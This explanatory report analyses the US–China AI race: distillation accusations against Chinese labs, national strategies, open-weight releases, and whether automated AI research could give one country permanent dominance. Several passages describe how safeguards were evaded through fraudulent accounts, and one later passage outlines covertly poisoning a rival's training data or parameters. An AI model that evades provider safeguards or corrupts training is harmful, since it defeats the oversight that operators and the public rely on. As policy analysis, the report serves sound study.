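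Training on copied answers also gives a student model little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. If it makes a mistake at the third step of a long task, it may face a situation that never came up in the teacher's successful attempts. Reinforcement learning addresses this by training a model on its own attempts. Lambert points out that generating those attempts uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and that another model's attempts cannot replace them.

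### Permitted and prohibited distillation

Developers routinely distil their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this a legitimate way to make smaller and cheaper versions. DeepSeek distilled some of an R1 model's reasoning into V3. A distilled model can even outperform the one it learned from. Lambert believes that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model once surpassed the larger Opus largely because Anthropic had distilled it so well from Opus.

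A company may distill another company's model if the owner permits it. The American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to write early training examples for its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. The terms of service for GPT and Claude prohibit using the models' outputs this way. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so the Chinese developers it accuses were not supposed to have access at all.

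American officials and some AI researchers disagree about whether prohibited distillation is theft. Officials called it stealing shortly after the release of Kimi K3, but *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who objected that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Breaking a company's terms is not the same as theft. Anthropic also alleges the use of stolen payment cards and login details, which would be a crime even if nobody trained a model on the answers.

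### The accusations

OpenAI raised the issue first. It began voicing concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to a US House committee accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, as Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. It has since accused people associated with Moonshot of similar efforts.

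Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. On 23 February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and Claude's reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic told senators in June that operators linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese developers of distillation. The table shows the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to each.

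| Developer | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai | not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
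| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – |
| SenseTime | not accused | no count | – |

The September counts add up to 190 million, which is the source of the "nearly 200 million" in news reports. Because the counts cover very different periods, they are a poor guide to who used Claude most heavily. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot about 250,000.

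The two figures for Alibaba overlap, so they cannot be added. If the June figure was complete, Alibaba must have made at least 122 million exchanges between 6 June and the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. That is possible, since Anthropic says the traffic peaked at nearly 3 million a day. But the June figure may have been incomplete, if Anthropic identified more of the accounts later.

SenseTime, a Chinese AI company best known for image recognition, is accused in the September report of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of secretly running a service that resold access to American models, and infers that MiniMax did so to collect the models' answers.

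### How strong is the evidence that it happened?

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's counts, because only Anthropic has the records. It competes with the developers it accuses, and it has used the accusations to argue for export controls. However, its claims are specific, and inventing such details about named rivals would be risky. For example, Anthropic says that account data in the Moonshot case matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees, and that other companies saw some of the same activity on their own systems.

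Some evidence comes from people close to the Chinese companies. In November 2026 a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had found it harder to get training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's instead. The source is anonymous, but the account contradicts the impression Moonshot gives in public and supports what its American rivals say.

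Chinese models sometimes introduce themselves as Claude. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, describes this as a side effect of training on Claude's answers. The habit is weaker evidence of distillation than the account data, since a model could also pick it up from Claude conversations that people have posted online.

### What the accused companies say

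Few of the companies have answered in detail. The three that Anthropic named in February had not replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond in September.

DeepSeek answered OpenAI's accusation during the peer review of its R1 paper. Gibney (2025) reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that DeepSeek told the reviewers R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, which may have included text by other AI models. The R1-Zero experiment supports DeepSeek's account, because most of that model's gains in mathematics came from reinforcement learning without any worked examples.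 But the reviewers could not inspect all the training data, and they reviewed only R1, so their review is not evidence about what DeepSeek did in 2026.

Moonshot denied the allegations about Kimi K3, telling China's *National Business Daily* that the model's gains came from original changes to its architecture (Liu, 2026, *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*). That may be true even if Moonshot also used distillation, since a better architecture makes all training more efficient, while distilled answers mostly help in post-training.

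On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July. Anthropic had published Fable's safety documentation on 9 June, but even the five weeks between then and Kimi K3's release would have left little time to collect Fable's answers and train on them. Lambert also thinks Fable probably had no effect on Kimi K3.

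Xian's reply does not address older models. Moonshot would have had several months to distill Opus 4.6, which came out in February. In its September report, Anthropic says that most of the requests it traced to Moonshot in one ten-day period went to Opus models, and the only attempt to distill Fable it describes is Z.ai's. This evidence supports a claim that Moonshot distilled Claude, but offers little support for Kratsios's claim about Fable.

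### How much did distillation contribute?

In February Anthropic wrote that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It says its own research shows that distillation can significantly improve a model's programming, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than Chinese developers collected. That research is directly relevant, but Anthropic published no figures from it.

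Lambert tried to estimate the value of the February exchanges from their volume. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. If each of Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the two companies together collected some 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3 had about 20 billion tokens of worked examples for post-training, so that much data could have improved a model meaningfully, but Lambert doubted that the data was crucial.

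At the same length per exchange, the September counts would come to between 1.9 and 4.8 trillion tokens. But developers did not use every exchange as a training example:

- Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in ten days and saved at least some of them.
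- Most of Z.ai's exchanges went into cleaning up material it had already collected.
- Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software and to research model designs. This is help from Claude too, but it is closer to hiring an engineer than to copying answers.

The benefit also does not grow in proportion to the number of exchanges. Lambert says that collections of worked examples have typically contained around a million prompts. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges could fill such a collection many times over, even if each example took dozens of exchanges. Even if the first million good examples help a great deal, another hundred million may add very little.

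Timing also limits how much some campaigns can explain. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, so the July traffic that makes up its September count could not have contributed to that model. The only earlier count Anthropic has published for DeepSeek is 150,000 exchanges. DeepSeek therefore came within about eight months of the American frontier with little help from distillation, unless it distilled other models, such as OpenAI's, or used Claude exchanges that Anthropic missed.

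A distillation campaign can be linked more closely to a result in the case of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Anthropic says that before releasing the model, Z.ai gave another American company's best model a series of hacking challenges to learn from its solutions, and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. The campaign may well have helped GLM-5.3 earn CAISI's top rating among open-weight models. But GLM-5.3 was about as far behind the frontier in hacking as GLM-5.2 had been, so the campaign at most helped Z.ai keep pace.

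People have also tried to infer distillation from a model's strengths and weaknesses. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that Kimi K3's weak results in hacking and mathematics could be a sign of it. Kratsios warned in a White House memo that distilled models can appear comparable on selected benchmarks, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. The argument is plausible because a student model improves most on the kinds of question its developer put to the teacher. But tuning a model to well-known tests or having too little compute for reinforcement learning would produce the same pattern.

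Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, drew the opposite conclusion, writing that Kimi K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone" (quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*). He works for one of Moonshot's competitors, so he had no obvious reason to flatter it. But few informed critics claim that distillation explains everything. Just Security, which takes the accusations seriously, says only that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

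The disagreement is therefore about degree. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post from June, argues that training on a frontier model's outputs is an efficient way to get a model started on reasoning, but far from the main reason for Chinese progress. Lambert agrees, and expects distillation to matter less as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. He thinks it is most useful when a model enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where American models are well ahead. Both views are expert judgements, not measurements. The June post and Lambert's February estimate also predate the September report, whose counts were more than ten times as high as those in February.

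### What happened when American companies tightened their defences?

If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, losing access should slow them down. Anthropic has provided a partial test by improving detection, adding identity checks and showing summaries instead of full reasoning. According to the Reuters report in The Business Times, such safeguards have slowed Moonshot's development and helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

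The report is good evidence that distillation was useful to both companies, because people close to a Chinese developer have little reason to exaggerate its dependence on American rivals. But the claim about each company comes from a single unnamed person, and neither source said how much of the delay the safeguards had caused. GLM-5.5 also has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, and a model that much larger could easily be delayed for other reasons.

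Both companies have also kept working. Z.ai credits a new design for the performance of its interim model, GLM-5.4, but nobody else has confirmed this. Moonshot has reportedly switched to Google's and Meta's models, which shows why one company's defences have a limited effect. Those defences also have to be nearly perfect, because even if Anthropic had blocked 99 per cent of Alibaba's exchanges, 1.5 million would still have got through.

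Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent companies more than large ones with their own data. Moonshot and Z.ai, the two companies in the Reuters report, are both independent. Chinese developers could also distill from each other's open-weight models, whose full output probabilities they can read. These models are weaker than the best American ones, but Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

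The releases of GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K4 will not settle how much Chinese models owe to distillation, because the American rule on rented chips took effect while defences against distillation were getting stronger. If either model is late or disappointing, it will be hard to tell whether its developer had too few answers from American models to train on or too few chips.

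## Are both countries trying to build the most capable AI first?

The leading American laboratories are openly trying to build the most capable AI first, and so are some of their Chinese rivals. The Chinese government also wants to lead the world in AI, but it has put more weight on getting AI into wide use and ending China's dependence on foreign chips. The American government wants to stay ahead, though it has not always treated that as its main aim.

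### What the American side wants

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", a phrase that Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* quotes as an example of reckless rhetoric. The rest of the plan is less narrowly focused. Its introduction predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards, and its policies cover electricity, exports and the use of AI in ordinary businesses as well as research. It also favours American open-weight models, to avoid leaving that market to China.

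Later statements are mostly about keeping a lead. In clips that the Brookings podcast played in June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially" and that he wanted to keep it that way, while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States could not lose "the AI arms race".

The US government's decisions on chips don't all fit the aim of staying ahead. Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, although large sales could greatly reduce the American advantage in compute. That decision makes more sense if winning means, as David Sacks put it, that the world runs on American technology. The November 2026 rule on rented chips fits the aim of staying ahead much better.

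American laboratories have a more definite goal. In the podcast, R. David Edelman points out that some were founded to develop AGI, or to make sure that someone develops it safely. Their backers are spending heavily, although much of the money pays for computers that serve customers rather than for pursuing AGI.

Common Dreams argues that companies and officials invoke China to justify an unpopular industry. They have a motive, since Gallup found that 71 per cent of Americans oppose data centres being built near them. There is also some evidence that they act on it, as *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology investors paid influencers to present China as a threat. But rivalry with China cannot be why the laboratories began pursuing human-level AI, because OpenAI's founders were writing about it in 2015,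 two years before the Chinese plan that first alarmed Washington.

### What the Chinese government wants

China's 2017 plan set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. RAND reports that by then, Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. Chinese planners therefore expect at least ten times as much from using AI as from selling it.

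The "AI+" plan, which the State Council (2025) released on 26 August, has the same emphasis. Its main targets are for the use of AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Some news summaries misreported this as a far more ambitious plan to integrate AI into 90 per cent of the economy. The plan has no comparable target for how capable Chinese models should be.

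China's legislature adopted the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 on 12 March 2026. According to the German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push*, the plan prioritizes the broad use of practical applications, rather than frontier research alone. The plan also includes frontier research. AI News lists commitments to work on new model architectures, core algorithms and high-performance chips, and Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) notes that the plan is the first major national policy document to mention AGI.

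A month later, Chan (2026) told a House committee in his testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. He may still be right, because mentioning AGI does not make it a priority. However, parts of the Chinese state are clearly interested in AGI. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) found in *Wuhan's AI Development* that leading state-funded institutes were exploring a different route to it, in which AI learns by acting in the world instead of mainly from text.

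Xi Jinping talks about AI mainly as a source of growth and a field for cooperation. In July 2026 he announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, Xiong (2026) reported for the state news agency in *Riding the wave of innovation*. In November he told business leaders in Shenzhen that countries should turn their "innovation strengths into growth momentum" (Gulf News, *Chinese President calls for stronger AI cooperation at APEC CEO Summit 2026*, 2026). Speeches to foreign guests are weak evidence of what a government wants, but the emphasis on growth matches the plans Beijing writes for its own officials.

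American intelligence agencies concluded in their 2026 threat assessment that China wants to overtake the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* calls the assessment hysterical, although China's own 2017 plan has the same date.

The best evidence about Beijing's priorities is probably its treatment of the H200. Chinese developers were short of compute and the United States was willing to sell, but Beijing in effect blocked the imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government would be very unlikely to do this if it expected the first country to reach AGI to win everything, but it might if it expected a long contest, since a domestic chip industry could matter more in 2035 than a few hundred thousand H200s do now. The decision is therefore good evidence against a sprint to AGI, but not against a wish to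 lead eventually. Beijing later exempted the largest companies, which shows that it has not ignored the effect on developers.

These priorities could change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how Chinese policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how the leadership judged the economy and China's technological position. If Chinese leaders came to think that AGI was close, they might well put more chips and money into building it.

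### One race or several?

Chan thinks China's AI industry as a whole is running several races at once. In his testimony, he named efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, and described open-weight models as a way to win users. In the podcast, he called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is convinced AI will transform the economy but is not fixated on matching the human mind.

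Robotics is the clearest case. Chan reports that the Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data. Robots are a major target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund. Chinese companies already make many of the batteries, sensors and motors that robots need, so they have an advantage in robotics that they lack in chips.

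American companies compete in these races too, and lead some of them. Chan acknowledges that Waymo and Tesla are widely seen as the leaders in self-driving cars. China does emphasize putting AI to use, but that doesn't mean it is ahead in adoption, and its reputation for adoption may be exaggerated. According to a *Foreign Affairs* article relayed by Minval Politika, Chinese hospitals and local governments adopted DeepSeek's models quickly but superficially, often on stand-alone machines not connected to their other software. Some small hospitals still kept patients' data on paper, so they had no suitable records for the model to work with.

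#### Chinese laboratories that want AGI

Other observers object that leading Chinese developers want AGI as much as American ones do. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in July 2024, "Our destination is AGI." He added that reaching it with limited resources required new model designs. DeepSeek, then, pursues efficiency as a way to compete for AGI.

Z.ai has a similar goal. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes its chief executive, Zhang Peng, who describes giving a model "hands and feet" so it can act in the world, observe the results and modify itself. Tang Jie, a Z.ai co-founder, showed the company's ambitions in his reply to Elon Musk about matching the American frontier. Moonshot has been just as competitive in practice, as its launch of Kimi K3 showed. Chan himself includes Alibaba among the companies that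 talk about AGI.

However, talk of AGI can mean little. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian mentions an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai whose owners make fun of the hype, and recommends asking what people mean by the term and who is using it. In both countries, a start-up that needs investors has a reason to promise AGI whether or not it expects to build it.

Companies' use of extra compute is a better guide to their aims. DeepSeek used its efficiency gains to build larger models, and ByteDance and Alibaba sought permission to install H200s in South-East Asia. These decisions suggest that the companies want to catch up with the frontier, and that Chinese developers spend less than American ones mainly because they have less money and fewer chips. Chan also gives limited chips and capital as one reason for China's approach, so his view is closer to his critics' than it first appears. He is mostly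 describing the government and the industry as a whole, while they are describing a few ambitious laboratories.

#### An industry of many developers

The structure of the Chinese industry also makes it hard to treat China as one competitor. Gul expects different Chinese developers to outperform American companies in different fields, as ByteDance has done in video. He sees this variety as a strength, because China would stay near the frontier even if one or two companies failed.

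But dozens of Chinese developers also divide a limited supply of chips, and each uses some of its compute to repeat experiments that others have done. If the Chinese government wanted above all to build the most capable model first, it could put the country's best researchers and chips into one or two companies, but so far it has let the developers compete.

Some people in the industry feel they are in a race they didn't choose. Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level chip software at DeepSeek, published a personal essay in September 2026, which ChinaTalk partly translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. He expects AI to match him at his job within a year. He reasons that if he stopped working on it, other companies' models would replace him anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race". This reasoning would apply even if all those companies were Chinese. But he also writes that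 he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control AGI, much as American executives say they don't want the Chinese Communist Party to. This is one employee's opinion, though ChinaTalk found overwhelming support for it among Chinese readers.

### Why do Chinese developers publish their weights?

The most obvious reason to release open-weight models is to reach more users. Customers can run them on their own computers, without sending their data to China. Edelman says American companies have told him privately they are uneasy about Chinese models but use them because they cost about 5 per cent as much as American ones. The strategy has worked by at least one measure. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and that Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

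Chinese developers also give up less revenue than American ones by publishing their models. According to the *Foreign Affairs* article, the American market for business software is about ten times the size of China's, and American companies use cloud services more than twice as much. A Chinese start-up that kept its model closed would therefore have far fewer paying customers at home than an American one would. Publishing also lets other companies supply the chips that run the model, which must appeal to a developer like Moonshot that has reportedly had to turn subscribers away.

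Openness also helps with recruitment. In his 2024 interview, Liang said that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing and that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work. Liu Shengyu says he joined DeepSeek and has stayed because of its commitment to open and cheap AI.

Finally, developers benefit from each other's publications, as Moonshot and DeepSeek have by adopting each other's methods. The state encourages publishing, and the five-year plan promises support for open-source communities, according to Particle News' *China Elevates 'AI Plus' in Five-Year Plan With Economy-Wide Adoption Target*. But the companies would probably publish without encouragement, because they have enough reasons of their own.

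Chinese labs have not generally moved towards closed models yet. Moonshot, Z.ai, Xiaomi and DeepSeek all published the weights of major models between June and September 2026. Alibaba is the main exception, since it kept Qwen3-Max closed while publishing smaller Qwen models. It has more to gain from closed models than the start-ups do, because it can sell access through its large cloud business. If start-ups begin to earn more from their models, they may find keeping them closed more attractive too.

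### How officials and internet users described DeepSeek

A government's strategy depends partly on how it interprets its rival's successes. To study this, Liu and Widder compared what was written about DeepSeek in the months after it released R1 in American government documents, articles from the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, and discussions on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They compared the main way each group described national control over technology, the scale of computing, and openness.

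The two governments drew opposite conclusions from the same Nvidia chips, as the first section described. Reddit users instead connected the chips with Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu celebrated R1 but pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. They were less triumphant than the state media, with good reason, because Chinese developers have struggled to replace Nvidia.

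Liu and Widder found that even after R1, neither government doubted that progress requires ever more computing power. American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build data centres and power plants.

They conclude from this that talk of a race helps to create one. Officials cite the race to justify spending and restrictions, which change what companies do, and then cite those changes as proof of the race. Export controls are the best example they give. DeepSeek succeeded with chips that had been weakened to comply with the controls, and American officials took its success as a reason for more controls.

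The study is limited to one company's model over a few months, and R1 was an unusually surprising release. Reddit has many users outside the United States, Zhihu's users are not typical of the Chinese public, and censorship affects what they can post. According to the article's headline, technology enthusiasts in both countries know the race is "unhinged", but discussing Nvidia's share price doesn't necessarily mean rejecting the idea of a race.

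Liu and Widder also write that the race is "not a fact that the commentary describes", but their evidence doesn't establish this. Commentary on R1 cannot show what Liang Wenfeng or Sam Altman is trying to build, and both have said they are trying to build AGI. The commentary does show that officials in both countries can treat almost any result as a reason to compete harder.

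## Would the first country to build very powerful AI win for good?

The first country to build very powerful AI could win for good only if it gained a large lead very quickly and its rivals could neither copy its AI nor stop it in time. That is possible, but the evidence so far shows only that AI helps with AI research. Nuclear weapons are probably the biggest obstacle to a permanent victory.

### The case for a permanent winner

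The philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose title refers to AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. Such an advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that Bostrom had "complete world domination" in mind.

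Ten years later, other writers applied the idea to the United States and China. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that countries with superintelligence would "wield complete dominance over those who don't". That November a commission that advises Congress recommended developing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites both as signs of a view gaining influence in Washington.

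The strongest case for a permanent winner has five premises:

1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research.
2. Better AI then builds better AI, so a small lead grows into a large one.
3. The leading country quickly turns its lead into military, cyber or economic dominance.
4. Its rivals cannot copy its AI, catch up or stop it in time.
5. The losing country ends up in a very bad position and stays there.

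If all five are true, the contest is close to zero-sum, because each country can be secure only if the other is not. But the argument fails if any of them is false. Someone who thought each premise 70 per cent likely, assuming the earlier ones were true, would have to put the chance that all five are true at 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. A one-in-six chance of permanent domination would still justify a great deal of effort to prevent it.

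### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic made a milder version of the argument in May 2026. It expects that by 2028 AI will resemble a "country of geniuses in a data center", and it describes two ways the competition could look by then.

In the first scenario, American officials have tightened export controls and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, so China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, they have not acted. Chinese models are only a few months behind, Chinese companies and the Chinese army put them to use faster, and cheap Chinese systems spread abroad. Anthropic wants a considerably longer lead than the four to ten months that most estimates gave in 2026.

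Anthropic mainly fears authoritarian rule. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and powerful AI might do that work instead. The company points to Xinjiang, in western China, where security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications.

Anthropic and critics of the race narrative, such as Colin Kahl in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, both reject the idea of a finish line. Anthropic describes a continuing competition on four fronts: model capability, use at home, spread abroad, and political stability while the economy changes. In its second scenario, China gains power although its models are slightly worse than American ones, so even on Anthropic's account, a small lead in capability does not decide the outcome.

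Other parts of the paper come closer to the idea of a permanent winner. Anthropic hopes to "lock in" the American lead and expects that lead to reinforce itself, because the country with the best AI attracts allies, customers and researchers, who help it stay ahead.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, goes further. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggests that a country with powerful AI facing one that is three years behind could be like Marines of the Second World War facing medieval swordsmen. That is a gap of roughly five centuries, more than even optimists about AI usually expect. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think AI will likely bring a century of technological progress in a decade, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). At that rate, a three-year lead would be worth 30 years of ordinary progress,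 about the gap between the armies of 1915 and 1945. That would still be a huge advantage, since only the army of 1945 had the atomic bomb. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think even faster progress is possible.

### Does automated research make a small lead grow?

AI already does much of the programming behind new AI. Amodei says models write most of the code at major AI companies, and Rendall and colleagues think this may be the early stage of a feedback loop. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes such help from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without people. Neither Amodei nor Anthropic's May paper claims that any company has reached that point.

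AI that speeds up programming speeds up research by less, because programming is only part of the work. Suppose programming takes up 40 per cent of a project and AI makes it ten times as fast. The other 60 per cent takes as long as before, so the whole project takes 60 + 4 = 64 per cent of the original time, which is only about 1.6 times as fast. Researchers spend much of the rest of their time waiting for experiments, which depend on chips.

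Fully automating AI research could have a much larger effect. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if together they sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

If an American laboratory reached that point seven months before a Chinese one, it would make 70 months' worth of progress at the old pace before its rival began to speed up. Its lead in capability would be ten times as large as before, but its lead in time would still be seven months, because the Chinese laboratory could then go through the same stages at the same speed. The American laboratory would have those seven months to use its advantage. If progress levelled off after that, its rival would catch up.

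A lead in time grows only if the leader moves through each stage faster than the follower, for instance because it has more chips for experiments. Anthropic claims that an advantage in compute compounds, which implies that the lead would grow. But the company offers no measurements, and estimates up to the autumn of 2026 do not show the Chinese lag growing steadily.

Experts disagree about how fast automated research would progress. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the argument that if more compute and data bring diminishing returns, extending the frontier is harder than catching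 up with it. In that case, automation might help both countries without letting the leader pull far ahead.

### How quickly does a better model become power?

Anthropic says that when a model gains a new military skill, the government that controls the model can use that skill in "weeks, not years". This is believable for hacking, because an attacker needs only the model and computers to run it on. Weapons take longer, because someone has to build them, supply them with fuel and spare parts, and train soldiers to use them.

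Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe used the history of technologies such as electricity to argue that AI is unlikely to bring sudden military dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that armies need large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and that robotics may not advance fast enough to make them quickly. An American lead in AI models would not automatically give the United States more drones, and China could have an advantage because of its strength in robot parts.

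The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that a country gains power by using AI throughout its economy, and that China may already be years ahead at this. Some Chinese hospitals have reportedly adopted AI only superficially, which casts doubt on China's lead. The argument about how countries gain power is more convincing, but it describes a slow competition in which neither side wins outright.

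Claude Mythos Preview could build a complete cyberattack tool about five months before Anthropic found a Chinese model that could do the same. In that time, selected organizations used Mythos Preview to find faults in their own software. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in the browser in a single month than in all of 2025. Those bugs stay fixed even after Chinese models acquire the same skill, so a lead of a few months can have lasting value. The lead gave the United States no visible dominance over China, but outsiders would probably not know if a government had also used the model to attack.

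### Could a rival copy the leader?

Copying has kept followers close to the leaders so far. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models repeatedly come close to the frontier within months. It adds "for now" because the pattern depends on whether leading companies can protect their work.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country may avoid being dominated by staying close to the leader. If AI capability rose through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 without being able to dominate one at level 29. If rivals keep copying, the leader may never get far enough ahead to dominate them.

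A laboratory that had automated its research could make copying harder by keeping its best models and methods to itself. Rivals could not then distil the models, which means training an imitation on their answers, and would have to steal them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies were generally at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, and that only at the top level could they keep out the best-equipped state attackers. Spies who stole a model's parameters would have the model itself, which is much better than a distilled imitation.

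But a country that steals the leader's model also needs chips to run it. According to the Institute for Progress, China has roughly a sixteenth of the United States' training compute. At that ratio, if the leader can run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, the rival can run 625. The leader's copies would also keep improving the model, so the rival would have to steal each new version to keep up.

Chinese chipmakers could eventually remove that handicap. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei told ChinaTalk that they would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years. He considered this almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to be between 2026 and 2030. His reasoning assumes that an advantage won by 2030 would last even after China caught up in chips several years later, which still needs to be shown.

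### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of military advantage from AI. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could cripple a rival's power grid or defeat its conventional forces, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent nuclear retaliation, and only this second kind of advantage would be a decisive strategic advantage.

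To achieve it, AI would have to find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or guide a missile defence that lets almost nothing through. Even such a defence may not be enough. If 300 warheads survived a first strike and the defence had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, three would get through on average. If the interceptions were independent, the chance of stopping all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Katzke and Futerman point out that even if the United States could win an all-out war with China, it would not accept the loss of a major city to do so.

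The political scientist James Fearon thinks countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues, who report his view, are less sure. They compare people predicting what a superintelligence could do to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason to be humble, but it isn't evidence that deterrence will fail. Searching the oceans for submarines would take many sensors as well as clever software, and rivals would probably notice some of the preparations.

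Deterrence protects a country only against threats serious enough to justify nuclear war. Neither China nor the United States would be likely to launch nuclear missiles over lost export markets or a hacked port. The losing country could therefore keep its independence but lose much of its influence. That would be bad for it, but it could recover.

### Could a bid for dominance defeat itself?

#### Sabotage

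A country that fears permanent defeat has a strong reason to stop its rival from winning. Hendrycks and colleagues base a theory of deterrence on this, in which a government that tries to achieve AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War principle that neither superpower would attack because the other could destroy it in return.

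The sabotage would escalate, starting with spies finding out what the project was doing. Hackers or bribed employees might then secretly corrupt the training data or the parameters. Engineers might not notice the interference, because training is unpredictable anyway. If that failed, the rival could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort fire missiles at the data centre itself. Building underground would offer little protection, because it can take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre, and the rival could act in the meantime.

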